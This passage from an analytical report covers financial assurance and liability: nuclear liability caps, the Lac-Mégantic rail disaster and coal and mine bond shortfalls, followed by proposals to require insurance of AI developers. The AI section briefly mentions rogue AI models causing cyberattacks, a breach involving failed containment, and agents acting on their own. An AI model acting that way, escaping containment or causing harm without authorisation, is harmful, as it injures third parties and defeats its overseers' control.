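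### The limit as a subsidy

Critics of Price-Anderson object that the limit lets nuclear companies avoid the full cost of the worst accidents, which makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. The size of this subsidy depends on how likely such accidents are, which nobody knows. An accident costing $90 billion would exceed the limit by about $74 billion. If each reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident every year, the subsidy would be worth $740,000 a year per reactor. At 1 in 10,000 it would be worth $7.4 million, several times the premium for a single-reactor site.

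The higher figure roughly matches the world's record of two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years. American reactors may well be safer than that average. In any case, $7.4 million is less than a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour that a large reactor produces. At these probabilities, the subsidy is too small to determine whether nuclear power can compete with gas.

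Defenders of the Act argue more persuasively that victims could receive less without it. Trout observes that a liability cap well above a company's assets takes nothing from victims if insurance or other reactor owners will pay up to the cap. If a utility worth $5 billion caused $90 billion of harm, victims would get at most $5 billion under unlimited liability, and they would have to share it with the company's other creditors. Under Price-Anderson, they would get about $16 billion.

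That answers the complaint about compensation better than the one about incentives. Unlimited liability would have put all of the $5 billion utility's assets at risk, whereas under Price-Anderson the utility keeps whatever is left after its own losses from the accident and the premiums. Congress could have required the same insurance and retrospective premiums without capping the liability of the company at fault. The industry would presumably resist that, since it still regards the limit as a condition of building new reactors.

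### Lac-Mégantic

Late on 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, a town of about 6,000 people in Quebec, and left it unattended for the night. A fire broke out on the lead locomotive, and firefighters shut down its engine, which had been keeping up the pressure in the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, and the hand brakes alone could not hold the train. It rolled about 11 kilometres downhill, derailed in the centre of the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

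Canada's Transportation Safety Board found that the engineer had set seven hand brakes when the train needed at least 17. It also blamed the railway's weak safety culture and poor supervision by the federal transport department.

The railway, the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic, had C$25 million of liability insurance. Canadian law at the time required "adequate" cover but set no minimum, and a federal agency judged what was adequate case by case. The company, a clear example of a judgment-proof firm, filed for bankruptcy protection in Canada and the United States a month after the accident, and its lines and equipment later sold for about US$16 million.

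Victims did much better than those figures suggest. By June 2015 about 25 companies and public bodies had agreed to pay roughly C$430 million into a settlement fund in exchange for protection from lawsuits. World Fuel Services, whose subsidiary had owned the oil, contributed the most, at US$110 million. Irving Oil, the refiner that was to receive the oil, and the federal government each paid C$75 million. Oil producers and companies that made or leased the tank cars also contributed, and the railway's liability insurer paid its C$25 million.

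The coverage ratio was therefore about 0.06. Even this overstates coverage, because the settlement was less than the full harm. The Quebec government alone had claimed C$409 million, which would have left almost nothing in the fund for the families.

As with BP after Deepwater Horizon, most of the money came from rich companies whose involvement no assurance rule had required. Unlike BP, these companies were not the operator. They paid because lawyers could plausibly argue that they had mislabelled the oil or supplied weak tank cars. Canadian Pacific, which had hauled the train for part of its journey, refused to contribute, and a Quebec judge ruled in 2022 that it was not liable. If the others had also refused and won in court, the victims would have had little beyond the C$25 million.

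### The Canadian reform

Parliament passed the Safe and Accountable Rail Act in 2015. The Act set minimum insurance requirements that rise with the amount of dangerous goods a railway carries in a year. It also made a railway liable for a crude oil accident without proof of fault. That liability is limited to the railway's minimum insurance unless the railway acted recklessly or meant to cause the harm.

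A new fund pays for losses above that level. Companies that ship crude oil by rail finance it through a levy, which began at C$1.65 a tonne in 2016 and rises with inflation. The design closely resembles the American system for oil tankers.

The table compares each level of insurance with a C$430 million disaster. The thresholds shown are for crude oil, and the Act sets different ones for toxic gases and other dangerous goods.

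| Crude oil carried in a year | Minimum insurance | Coverage ratio | Left for the fund to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | C$25 million | 0.06 | Not applicable |
| Under 100,000 tonnes | C$100 million | 0.23 | C$330 million |
| 100,000 to 1.5 million tonnes | C$250 million | 0.58 | C$180 million |
| 1.5 million tonnes or more | C$1 billion | 2.3 | Nothing |

The train at Lac-Mégantic carried roughly 6,300 tonnes of oil, so sixteen such trains in a year would have put the railway in the C$250 million insurance band. The railway had been moving oil regularly and probably met that threshold. Insurance at that level would have covered a little over half of the settlement, ten times as much as the railway's insurance did in 2013.

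The fund could have paid the remaining C$180 million if the accident had happened after it reached the government's target of C$250 million. At the original rate, reaching that target required levies on about 150 million tonnes of oil, which would have taken 15 years if shippers sent 10 million tonnes a year. Until the fund is full, the government can lend it the difference and recover the loan from later levies, so victims should not have to wait for the money to build up.

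On paper, then, the reform would have covered the settlement, but it does less to make railways careful. Oil shippers pay the levy, which is the same whichever railway carries the oil. A small railway still has no more to lose once its insurance runs out, although an insurer with C$250 million at stake has far more reason to ask about hand brakes than one with C$25 million.

The bands also depend on how much oil a railway carries, not where it carries it. If the same train had derailed in the middle of Montreal, it could have killed many more people, but the railway would have needed the same C$250 million of insurance.

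## How often and why the assured sums fell short

The table compares the assured sum with the cost in ten of the preceding cases. Some of the costs are estimates or running totals because the work is unfinished.

| Case | Kind of duty | Assured sum | Cost | Coverage ratio | Who paid the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 closed metal mines on federal land, 2004 | End-of-life | $69.0 million | $136.0 million | 0.51 | Government agencies and one bankrupt operator paid $10.6 million; $56.4 million had no source |
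| Forfeited coal permits in West Virginia, to 2019 | End-of-life | $35.9 million | $358.7 million | 0.10 | The state's bond pool |
| 295 federal oil and gas wells under an average nationwide bond, if the operator had failed | End-of-life | $198,000 | $10 million to $59 million | 0.003 to 0.02 | The public |
| Exide smelter | End-of-life, plus pollution of nearby homes | About $26.5 million | More than $750 million | 0.035 | Almost all of it California |
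| Eagle mine | End-of-life bond spent on an accident | About C$105 million | About C$175 million by October 2025 | 0.6 | The Yukon government |
| Athos I oil spill | Accident | $45 million | $143 million | 0.31 | Mostly the federal spill fund, with a claim on CITGO |
| Deepwater Horizon | Accident | At most $150 million | About $55 billion | Under 0.003 | BP and its partners |
| Three Mile Island | Accident | $140 million | $71 million | 2.0 | Nobody needed to |
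| Fukushima | Accident | ¥120 billion | ¥13.76 trillion expected | 0.009 | A state-backed corporation, which nuclear companies are partly repaying |
| Lac-Mégantic | Accident | C$25 million | About C$430 million | 0.06 | Other companies and public bodies |

Of the cases listed, only Three Mile Island had enough cover. But a list like this will always make assurance look worse than it is, because a mine that its owner cleans up on time doesn't lead to a hearing. To correct for that, we would need to know how often operators default, and how often the assurance is too small when they do.

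### How often operators default

Coal at least has a record of successes. Regulators released bonds on about 2.7 million acres between 1978 and 2017, according to the National Mining Association (2017). Some of the early acreage cannot have met the present five-year test for vegetation, because that test dates only from 1977. The total for 2008 to 2016 was about 390,000 acres.

Over nearly the same period, operators forfeited more than 450 assurances, and 12 of the 25 coal states had no forfeitures. GAO counted assurances instead of acres, and some mines had several assurances, so dividing one figure by the other would not give a default rate.

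The released land is also a small part of the total. In 2016 regulators held assurance for mines permitted to disturb about 2.3 million acres, and they released fewer than 40,000 acres that year. At that pace, releasing the rest would take more than 50 years. Much of that land is at working mines and is not in default, but nobody can yet count it as a success.

The closest thing to a default rate for metal mines comes from a survey that James Kuipers wrote for the National Wildlife Federation in 2000. Tawil says it covered 150 large mines in the western United States, and Boyd says it found 26 in bankruptcy as of 1999. That is about one in six. Metal prices had been low, so the rate was probably higher than usual, and a bankrupt mine can find a buyer and still meet its obligations.

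The 48 unreclaimed operations in GAO's 2005 survey are harder to interpret because GAO did not report how many operations had closed, which is the right number to compare them with. They were 2% of the roughly 2,500 operations that had assurance at the time, but most of those had not closed, so they could not yet have failed.

### How often the bond was enough after a default

The evidence is better for operators that defaulted. Regulators found 52% of the forfeited coal assurances sufficient and 22% insufficient, and had not decided about the rest, so the true share of sufficient bonds is between 52% and 78%. Assurance fell short at 25 of the 48 metal mines, so it was enough at no more than 23 (48%). Bonds on failed mines have therefore been enough about half the time, and perhaps somewhat more often for coal.

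The coal figure leaves out bond pools, so it most likely misses many of the forfeitures in West Virginia, one of the three states with the most. State officials told GAO that some bonds fell short because operators had departed from the approved mining plan.

No comparable figure seems to exist for oil and gas wells. States count orphaned wells and record what they spend on plugging them, but apparently not how often a forfeited bond covered the cost. For hazardous waste sites, there are reviews of owners' estimates but no national count of forfeitures.

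Oil spills from ships provide the best data for calculating how often assurance falls short. Only about 0.3% of the spills that GAO counted led to claims for costs above the shipowner's limit. Reactor and oil train disasters are too few to calculate a rate. Assurance for accidents has usually been enough, but when it has fallen short, it has often left nearly the whole cost uncovered. End-of-life bonds fall short more often but, at least for metal mines, by a smaller share of the cost.

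### What surety companies lost

Sureties' losses give an indirect measure of default. GAO's *Surface Mining* (1988) found that premiums on reclamation bonds exceeded losses and expenses throughout 1980 to 1986. Sureties charged coal operators 5% to 6% of the bond's value for a five-year term, or 1% to 1.2% a year. If they still charged that in 2001, when losses on most reclamation bonds were 34.5% of premiums, they were losing about 0.35% to 0.4% of the guaranteed sum each year, or 7% to 8% over the 20-year life of a mine.

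That is a rough figure from a single year, but it suggests that most bonded operators finish the work. Losses can be much lower in good years. EPA's *CERCLA 108(b) Hardrock Mining and Mineral Processing Evaluation of Markets* (2016) reports a loss ratio of 3.3% for commercial surety, although that category also includes bonds for customs duties, court costs and business licences.

Sureties' losses are low partly because they are selective about their clients. GAO found that they turn riskier clients away, whereas other insurers charge them more. In the 1980s some sureties demanded collateral worth the full value of the bond. Schubert (2002), testifying to Congress for the surety industry, said that a surety also considers whether the client could repay it after a default. A forfeiture may therefore cost the surety little or nothing in the end.

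A low loss rate also doesn't show that bonds are large enough. Early and colleagues point out that a surety never owes more than the sum on the bond. If a site needs ten times that much, the surety's loss is the same as if the bond had covered the full cost.

### Six causes of the shortfalls

Most shortfalls have more than one cause. The next table puts each case where the evidence seems strongest.

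| Cause | End-of-life obligations | Accident liability |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate made by the operator | Paradise Peak mine (0.05); 89 of 100 hazardous waste sites | Seldom applies, because the law usually sets the sum |
| Sum fixed in law and rarely raised | Federal oil wells; West Virginia coal | Athos I; Deepwater Horizon; Fukushima |
| Harm outside the estimate | Zortman-Landusky mine (0.68); Exide; Eagle | Exclusions in insurance policies |
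| Promise backed only by the promisor | Arimetco's corporate guarantees; Alpha's self-bond | TEPCO's liability above its security |
| Defaults that come together | ERP's coal mines (at most 0.54) | Possible for reactor owners after a national shutdown |
| Political resistance to a larger sum | Federal oil wells; offshore platforms | The cap on offshore damages; the abandoned Superfund rule |

Lac-Mégantic does not fit neatly anywhere, because Canadian law set no figure.

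Operators' low cost estimates did far more damage at the metal mines than failed guarantors and sureties did. Some of those estimates may have been honest. The bond at Zortman-Landusky rose from $750 an acre in 1982 to $37,000 an acre in 1998 and was still too small. But a witness at a 1986 congressional hearing said that coal states were accepting operators' figures without checking them.

Estimates can also fall too readily. In 2017 Wyoming cut one coal mine's assurance by almost $35 million, mainly because fuel had become cheaper and the mine could share equipment with a neighbour. If fuel prices rise again, the company may by then be unable to restore the money.

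Inflation explains much of the shortfall in fixed sums for a single old oil well, since the 1960 federal bond, adjusted for prices, would now fall within the range of plugging costs. It explains very little of the shortfall in a catastrophe. Doubling the $150 million maximum for offshore facilities would have raised the ratio of assured sum to cost for Deepwater Horizon to only about 0.005. Failure to adjust for inflation also accounts for only a small part of the claims above the limits for ship spills. Indexing a sum to prices is worthwhile, but it doesn't correct a sum that the legislature originally set too low.

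**Harm outside the estimate.** In an extreme case, the Pennsylvania coal company Glacial Minerals went bankrupt in the early 1990s and left 28 mines discharging polluted water. Its bonds paid for treatment at three of them. At Exide, most of the cost came from pollution that had already escaped, and at Eagle most of it came from an accident, so a more accurate closure estimate would not have helped much at either site.

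A self-bond is a mining company's unbacked promise to pay for reclaiming its land. Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* reports that, at the height of the coal bankruptcies, bankrupt companies held $2.4 billion of the country's $3.86 billion in self-bonds. When GAO later recommended abolishing self-bonds, a mining industry spokesman told Courthouse News that GAO had not cited a single self-bonded company that failed to reclaim its land. This is a fair point about losses, but it is much less reassuring about risk, because the largest companies avoided default by reorganising. Any accident liability above the insured sum is also an unbacked promise, which BP could keep but TEPCO could not.

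**Simultaneous defaults.** More than 50 coal companies went bankrupt within a decade, according to a report cited by Canary Media. The law review article *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* argues that the move to renewable energy creates a similar systemic risk for cleanup obligations generally. Seven sureties that wrote coal reclamation bonds in four Appalachian and Midwestern states also became insolvent within about three years from July 1985, affecting nearly 400 operators and more than $50 million in bonds.

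In GAO's survey of those operators, a third had not replaced any of their bonds. GAO thought the true share was higher, since operators that had gone out of business were less likely to reply. Most accidents happen independently, so insurers can spread the risk more easily, unless the same companies must all pay for one disaster.

Officials usually knew that the sums were too low, but political resistance let the other causes persist for decades after auditors had described them. In 1997 EPA's inspector general found strong agreement among agency staff that bonds for metal mines were largely inadequate, and blamed "unreasonably low bond ceilings" in some states. The inspector general also found mine owners converting federal land to private land to get a smaller bond.

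Governments can also set low bonds deliberately. Yang and Davis (2021), in *Why don't environmental bonds fully cover reclamation costs?*, show that a government trying to maximise its revenue may reasonably ask for less than the full cost, because a large bond can discourage mining and reduce the government's income from it. This helps explain low bonds but does less to justify them, since a government that also counted the harm to neighbours and wildlife would presumably want a larger bond.

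### Limits that better estimates would not remove

Bonds have limits even when the estimate behind them is perfect. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991 working paper; journal article 1993) draws on research about employment. An employer who cannot watch a worker all day could demand a deposit and keep it if the worker slacks. The paper examines three obstacles to such deposits that also apply to environmental bonds: moral hazard, firms' lack of ready cash and legal restrictions.

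Moral hazard can also affect whoever holds the deposit. An employer might accuse a good worker of slacking to keep the deposit, and a regulator might find fault with good reclamation for the same reason. Boyd thinks this risk is small if the bond sets out clear criteria and an independent court can review the decision. In 1999 a federal appeals court rejected an increase that the Forest Service had demanded in a miner's bond, citing evidence that conditions at the site had not worsened.

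Regulators have more often been too slow to claim a bond than too quick, as Wyoming was with Alpha and West Virginia was with ERP. They have good reason to wait, because forfeiture leaves the agency with a site to clean up, often with too little money, and usually ends any hope that the operator will do the work.

Lack of cash is a more serious problem, and surety bonds solve it mainly for companies with good credit. After the insolvencies of the 1980s, larger coal operators replaced 75% of the value of their lost bonds with new surety bonds, while smaller operators replaced only 10%. Smaller operators also had to pledge more collateral, an average of 25% compared with less than 10% for larger ones.

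*Rethinking the Function of Financial Assurance for End-of-Life Obligations* (Mackie and Besco, 2020) proposes that energy companies set aside the whole cost before they start, in a reserve that other creditors cannot touch. That would remove most of the causes in the table, but not bad estimates or unforeseen harms. It would also make the cash shortage as severe as possible, since the company would need the money before the project earned anything.

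The legal restrictions matter most when it is hard to prove who caused the harm. In 1992 a Pennsylvania tribunal ruled that the state had wrongly withheld a coal company's bond over a polluted discharge, because the state had not shown that the water came from the company's permitted area. Shogren and colleagues' main example was farm runoff, in which pollution from many fields mixes before anyone can measure it. A bond works well for a duty that an inspector can check, such as filling a pit, but less well for a new activity with uncertain effects, even though some economists had recommended bonds for that use.

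### Boyd's verdict

Boyd surveyed many of these faults in 2001 and still concluded that assurance rules significantly improve cost recovery, deterrence and enforcement. Boyd's main criticism was that the requirements may "not go far enough".

The claim about cost recovery stands up best. The fair comparison is with what the public would have collected without any assurance, and three cases give some idea of that:

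| Case | From assurance | From the operator's other assets |
|---|---|---|
| 43 closed metal mines | $69 million | About $1 million |
| Exide | About $26.5 million | $2.6 million |
| Taylor Energy | $432 million | $43 million |

In each case assurance supplied at least ten times as much. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to assurance, because a company that had not tied up money in a trust or as collateral might have had more left at the end. But its owners or lenders might equally have taken that money first. A coverage ratio of 0.5 is poor by Boyd's standard of full cover, but still far better than a bankruptcy court would probably have produced.

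Boyd had to rely mostly on theory to argue that financial assurance deters harm. Later studies of Texas oil wells and Michigan fuel tanks support that claim, but both concern common, fairly predictable harms and many small operators. There is no comparable evidence that compulsory cover prevents rare disasters.

Courts have helped enforce assurance requirements. Boyd cites several rulings that bankruptcy does not excuse a company from posting assurance or restoring its land. In another case, a court fined the manufacturer Ekco $4.6 million for failing to provide valid assurance, and an appeals court reduced the fine only slightly. These rulings help less against a company that has run out of money and can no longer find a surety.

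Boyd was too confident that assurance would be available. The paper treats the shortage of coal bonds in the 1980s as a short-term problem, but within about a year of its publication sureties were abandoning metal mines. At 1% to 3% of the bond's value, assurance is cheap for the companies that can get it, but these prices don't measure how many careful companies can't get it.

Boyd also warned that many of the largest obligations had not yet come due, and 25 years later this is still partly true. A hazardous waste landfill that closed in 1996 is only now reaching the end of its 30 years of guaranteed care.

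## Proposals for compulsory insurance of AI developers

Several writers want the law to require AI developers to insure against the harm their systems might cause. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes that insurers do much of the work of a safety regulator. In December 2025, Trout, the researcher who studied the nuclear insurers, proposed a narrower requirement that would cover only catastrophes. Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and would probably gain business from either proposal.

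### Insurers in place of auditors

Weil's proposal responds to a rival plan, in which developers would hire government-licensed private auditors. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require this of the largest developers. Connecticut has created a pilot programme with up to five such auditors. Weil objects that an auditor who depends on developers for repeat business will tend to be lenient with them, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis with the companies that paid them.

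Under Weil's proposal, the government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent, while the insurers would judge how safe the AI systems were. Developers would pay the insurers that assess them, but an insurer would lose money if it underestimated the risk. Insurers would base premiums on what they can observe before any loss, such as training compute, safety test results and how widely the developer deploys its models. They would charge more where the evidence was unclear.

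A policy would cover the whole company, usually for a year. The insurer would reassess the risk sooner after certain changes, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let other people run and modify it).

Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing body, which began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who were paying for electrical fires. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are the ones it might burn, so they want an honest test. But the victim of a cyberattack by a rogue AI model may never have dealt with its developer, and the developer's customers have much less reason to care whether the tests are honest.

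The proposal's weak point is the insurer's solvency. A developer can shop for a lenient insurer, as it can for a lenient auditor, and an insurer with little capital has little to lose by being lenient. Most of West Virginia's coal bonds ended up with a surety of that kind. Weil says the government could supervise the insurers without expertise in AI. That seems too optimistic, because a supervisor cannot tell how much capital an insurer needs without some idea of how likely AI accidents are and how many of the insurer's clients a single accident could affect.

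Weil gives no figure for the minimum cover and accepts that no private insurer could pay for the worst cases. The requirement would therefore apply to losses that private insurers have the capital to pay. For more extreme risks, Weil would keep public oversight, require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and make them liable in court for false ones. The government could also share the largest losses, as it does for terrorism insurance, where federal law caps total payouts at $100 billion a year.

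### A requirement for catastrophes only

Trout proposes a different design, which would require developers to insure only against catastrophes, because their own incentives are weakest there. The market already rewards developers for fixing everyday faults, since a company whose chatbot invents facts loses customers, but it offers no such reward for preventing a rare catastrophe. Ideally, the cover would come from one specialised mutual insurer owned by the developers.

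Some survey evidence supports this view of the industry's priorities. About 70% of machine-learning experts said safety research should have more priority. When the question included biased AI among its examples of safety problems, about the same share wanted more priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the more neglected kind. The inference is plausible, but a change in the wording of one survey question is fairly weak evidence for it.

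Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that a mutual insurer would pay for safety research that no single developer wants to fund, because rivals can copy the results. A mutual that insured the whole industry would benefit no matter which company used the results. It could also inspect its members and require common standards, as the nuclear industry's mutual does.

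Trout would first have the government encourage developers to set up the mutual themselves. American law already shields insurers from much of antitrust law, provided the mutual does not arbitrarily exclude a developer. If the industry did nothing, the government could make catastrophe cover compulsory and more or less force insurers to offer it through a joint company.

The law would not accept a pure captive, which insures only its parent company. Trout says that Google and Microsoft already insure themselves this way. A captive can fail along with its parent, as at hazardous waste sites, and it can hardly refuse to cover its parent.

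A mutual of AI developers would have far fewer members than the American nuclear scheme, so it would spread risk badly. If six developers shared a $20 billion loss equally, each would owe about $3.3 billion, or 17% of the total, whereas each reactor bears about 1% of a shared nuclear loss. The developers would, however, have a strong reason to watch one another.

AI developers are also direct rivals. An electric utility that opened its plant to the industry's inspectors seldom revealed its plans to a competitor for the same customers, but an AI developer that did the same would. Trout regards the race for market share as one of the main reasons developers neglect safety. This race may also be the main obstacle to a mutual insurer.

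### Whether developers could pay $20 billion

Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most $20 billion for one company, and tested whether AI developers are judgment-proof by asking which of them could survive an unexpected liability of that size. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions of dollars, but a few companies combine several policies.

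The estimate is an upper bound, and the actual figure for AI is probably well below it. Private insurers offer an American nuclear site only $500 million of liability cover, even after almost 70 years of compulsory nuclear insurance.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft pass the test easily. Each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars when Trout collected the figures in mid-2025. The table gives Trout's figures for some of the private companies. OpenAI's revenue is for 2024, and the other companies' revenue is a yearly rate based on recent sales.

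| Company | Valuation | Revenue | $20 billion as a share of valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $300 billion | $3.7 billion | 7% |
| xAI | $80 billion | $100 million | 25% |
| Anthropic | About $60 billion | About $2 billion | 33% |
| Scale AI | About $13 billion | About $900 million | 154% |
| Mistral | About $6 billion | About $30 million | 333% |

Trout thought OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise $20 billion if the accident did not scare investors away. xAI had Elon Musk's fortune behind it and a very expensive supercomputer. The smaller start-ups would probably go bankrupt.

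These numbers go out of date quickly. OpenAI's revenue grew about eighteenfold between 2022 and 2024, and by July 2026 Weil described an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars for computing power. The leading start-ups can probably absorb a larger loss now than they could in mid-2025.

But victims cannot collect a company's valuation, which mostly reflects hopes of future profit that the accident itself could destroy. Much of a start-up's remaining value lies in its staff, who can leave. BP, by contrast, had oil fields to sell after Deepwater Horizon. Weil compares possible harms with what AI companies would fetch in liquidation, and by that measure even the largest start-ups look much weaker than the table suggests.

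Trout concludes, with some surprise, that commercial rivalry and overconfidence are bigger problems in the AI industry than inability to pay damages. The company most willing to race ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Trout suggests that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash.

BP was grossly negligent despite its wealth, which supports Trout's argument. If Trout is right, compulsory insurance would make large developers safer mainly through the insurer's inspections and conditions. The extra money would still matter to victims and affect smaller companies' incentives.

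### How little of a catastrophe the premium would reflect

COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Weil thinks a catastrophe involving AI could cost as much or more. Trout estimates that all American property and casualty insurers together have $1.1 trillion available to absorb losses, about one-fifteenth of the estimated cost of COVID-19.

Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $16 trillion loss. The expected cost to society is $16 billion a year. If the developer's insurance policy is capped at $20 billion, the insurer's expected payout is $20 million a year, so the premium reflects 1/800 of the expected cost.

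The next table shows who would gain from a precaution that halved the chance of this catastrophe, assuming the developer is worth $300 billion and would lose all of it.

| | Loss in the catastrophe | Expected loss per year | Yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $16 trillion | $16 billion | $8 billion |
| Developer | $300 billion | $300 million | $150 million |
| Insurer | $20 billion | $20 million | $10 million |

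If the precaution cost $200 million a year, its benefit to society would be 40 times its cost. But it would save the developer and insurer only $160 million combined, so neither would have a financial reason to pay for it. The insurance also adds very little to the incentive that a developer this rich already had.

The premium would be well above $20 million, because an insurer also charges for the capital it ties up. Trout assumes that American insurers charge an average of 2% to 3% of the sum they cover. At that rate, $20 billion of cover would cost $400 million to $600 million a year. At the 0.3% that nuclear sites pay, it would cost $60 million. These premiums would have been between 1.6% and 16% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024. Even $60 million would pay for a serious team of inspectors, but a high premium encourages precautions only if the insurer reduces it for developers who take them.

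Weil answers that many of the precautions that prevent ordinary losses also make catastrophes less likely. Suppose the same developer also has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, roughly what the NotPetya cyberattack cost worldwide in 2017. The policy would cover the full loss, so the expected payout is $100 million a year. A precaution that halved both this risk and the risk of catastrophe would save the insurer an expected $60 million a year, compared with $10 million for halving the risk of catastrophe alone.

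How far this helps depends on how much the precautions against small accidents overlap with those against large ones. Weil gives the example of a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which weakened safeguards and failed containment were to blame. Stronger containment would plausibly help against both. But a safeguard that stops a model from helping someone make a biological weapon might not prevent a single insurance claim in an ordinary year.

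Weil has also proposed that courts award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that almost happened. If a developer's carelessness had created a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $16 trillion loss, the damages would be $16 billion. A large developer could pay that, but nobody could pay for the catastrophe itself. The probability would be hard to prove, because a court would have to estimate the chance of an event that did not happen. Changing the estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would cut the damages to $1.6 billion.

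### The lesson of cyber insurance

In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand insurance against cyberattacks. Officials hoped that insurers would find out which protections worked and reward clients for using them, faster than any regulator could. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the cyberinsurance market grew but did little to improve security, and that the same will happen with AI.

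Insurers mostly relied on long questionnaires instead of testing their clients' systems. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Since insurers could not measure security well, most based their prices on a client's revenue and industry, so a client that spent more on security paid much the same premium. In Shavell's model, a flat premium like this removes the incentive to take care.

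Insurers also failed to anticipate a wave of ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020, in which criminals locked victims' files and demanded payment. Schwarcz and Wolff report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that insurers then doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. Insurers learned less from the attacks than they might have, because the lawyers they supplied to clients sometimes did not want investigators to record which protections had been in place, since such a record could help somebody sue the client.

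Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be worse for AI. There are many kinds of AI incident that companies do not have to report, and few insurers employ people who could examine an AI system. An insurer that insists on a thorough inspection may lose clients to one that does not. Many businesses also depend on the same few models, so a single fault could lead to claims from a large share of an insurer's clients. Schwarcz and Wolff would prefer laws that require developers to report incidents and test their models.

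This is good evidence about how insurers behave when they cannot easily see a risk. It is weaker evidence about how insurance affects security, because neither article compares attacks on insured and uninsured companies the way Yin and colleagues compared leaks from fuel tanks in different states. Such a comparison might well give different results from theirs, because insurers can assess a fuel tank much more easily than a computer network or an AI model.

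Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan their clients' systems continuously, and insurers broadly agree on certain protections clients must have. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' caution in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers sometimes require it, but doubt insurers can make sure clients set it up properly.

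Trout argues that even crudely priced insurance would do some good, because a premium that rises with the scale of a developer's business would discourage the developer from expanding too fast. That is true, but such a premium would slow careful and careless developers equally.

A stronger reply is that the leading AI developers are few and large, so an insurer could inspect each of them, as nuclear insurers inspect every plant. A cyber insurer with thousands of modest policies cannot send engineers to every client. Trout adds that an insurer can cheaply test a live AI system by attacking it, which nobody can do with a reactor. The insurer would still need the developer's cooperation to test unreleased models.

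On pricing, Weil notes that insurers covered satellite launches before anyone had a record of losses. Trout reports that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected about one serious incident in every 400 reactor-years, while a government report put it at one in 20,000. The insurers' estimate was much closer to the actual rate. This is encouraging, but reactors of the same basic design ran for decades, which gave insurers time to learn. An insurer might have only months to study an AI model before the developer replaced it.

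Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, and note that cyber insurance has become a $16.5 billion business in the United States. This growth shows that insurers can make money from a new and poorly understood risk, but it does not answer Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint that insurers did so without making their clients much safer.

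### What insurers cover and exclude now

Most existing cover for AI is "silent", meaning that the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. Trout describes three kinds of policy that might pay. Professional liability cover for technology companies could apply if an AI agent gives a client wrong information or writes faulty code. General liability cover could apply if an agent built into a physical product injures someone. A few cyber policies might pay if an agent opens a security hole.

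Brokers expect existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright claims. Courts usually side with the policyholder when the wording is ambiguous, which gives insurers a reason to clarify it. Trout finds that insurers are writing more exclusions as losses rise. In November 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

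Other insurers explicitly cover AI risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, according to Weil. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for chatbot errors, and some cyber insurers now cover fraud that uses faked video or voices.

Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. The policies also limit what the insurer will pay for any one error, however many people sue over it. One or more of these terms would probably apply to the most feared AI accidents.

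Developers already struggle to insure much smaller risks. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot buy as much cover as they need because insurers are wary of multibillion-dollar lawsuits against the two companies. If insurers won't fully cover those, a law requiring $20 billion of catastrophe cover would have to create most of the supply of that cover as well as the demand for it. New guarantors for AI would also lack any backing comparable to that of the shipowners' clubs.

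Silent cover could also disappear suddenly. After paying out $32.5 billion for the attacks of September 11, insurers restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Major building projects stalled because banks would not lend without it, and the government had to intervene. Trout thinks an AI disaster could have a similar effect on businesses that depend on AI.

Generative AI fails three of the nine criteria that insurers usually use to judge whether they can insure a risk, and struggles with five more, according to a 2025 assessment that CSIS cites. CSIS considers the most basic failure to be that insurers cannot see which models their clients use, what they use them for, or whether the promised controls exist. Requiring developers and their customers to share this information might help the insurance market as much as requiring them to buy insurance.

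### Liability bills and the money behind them

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so a requirement to carry it achieves little where the law is unclear. The Trump administration has said it prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. But according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the main American law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acts by itself.

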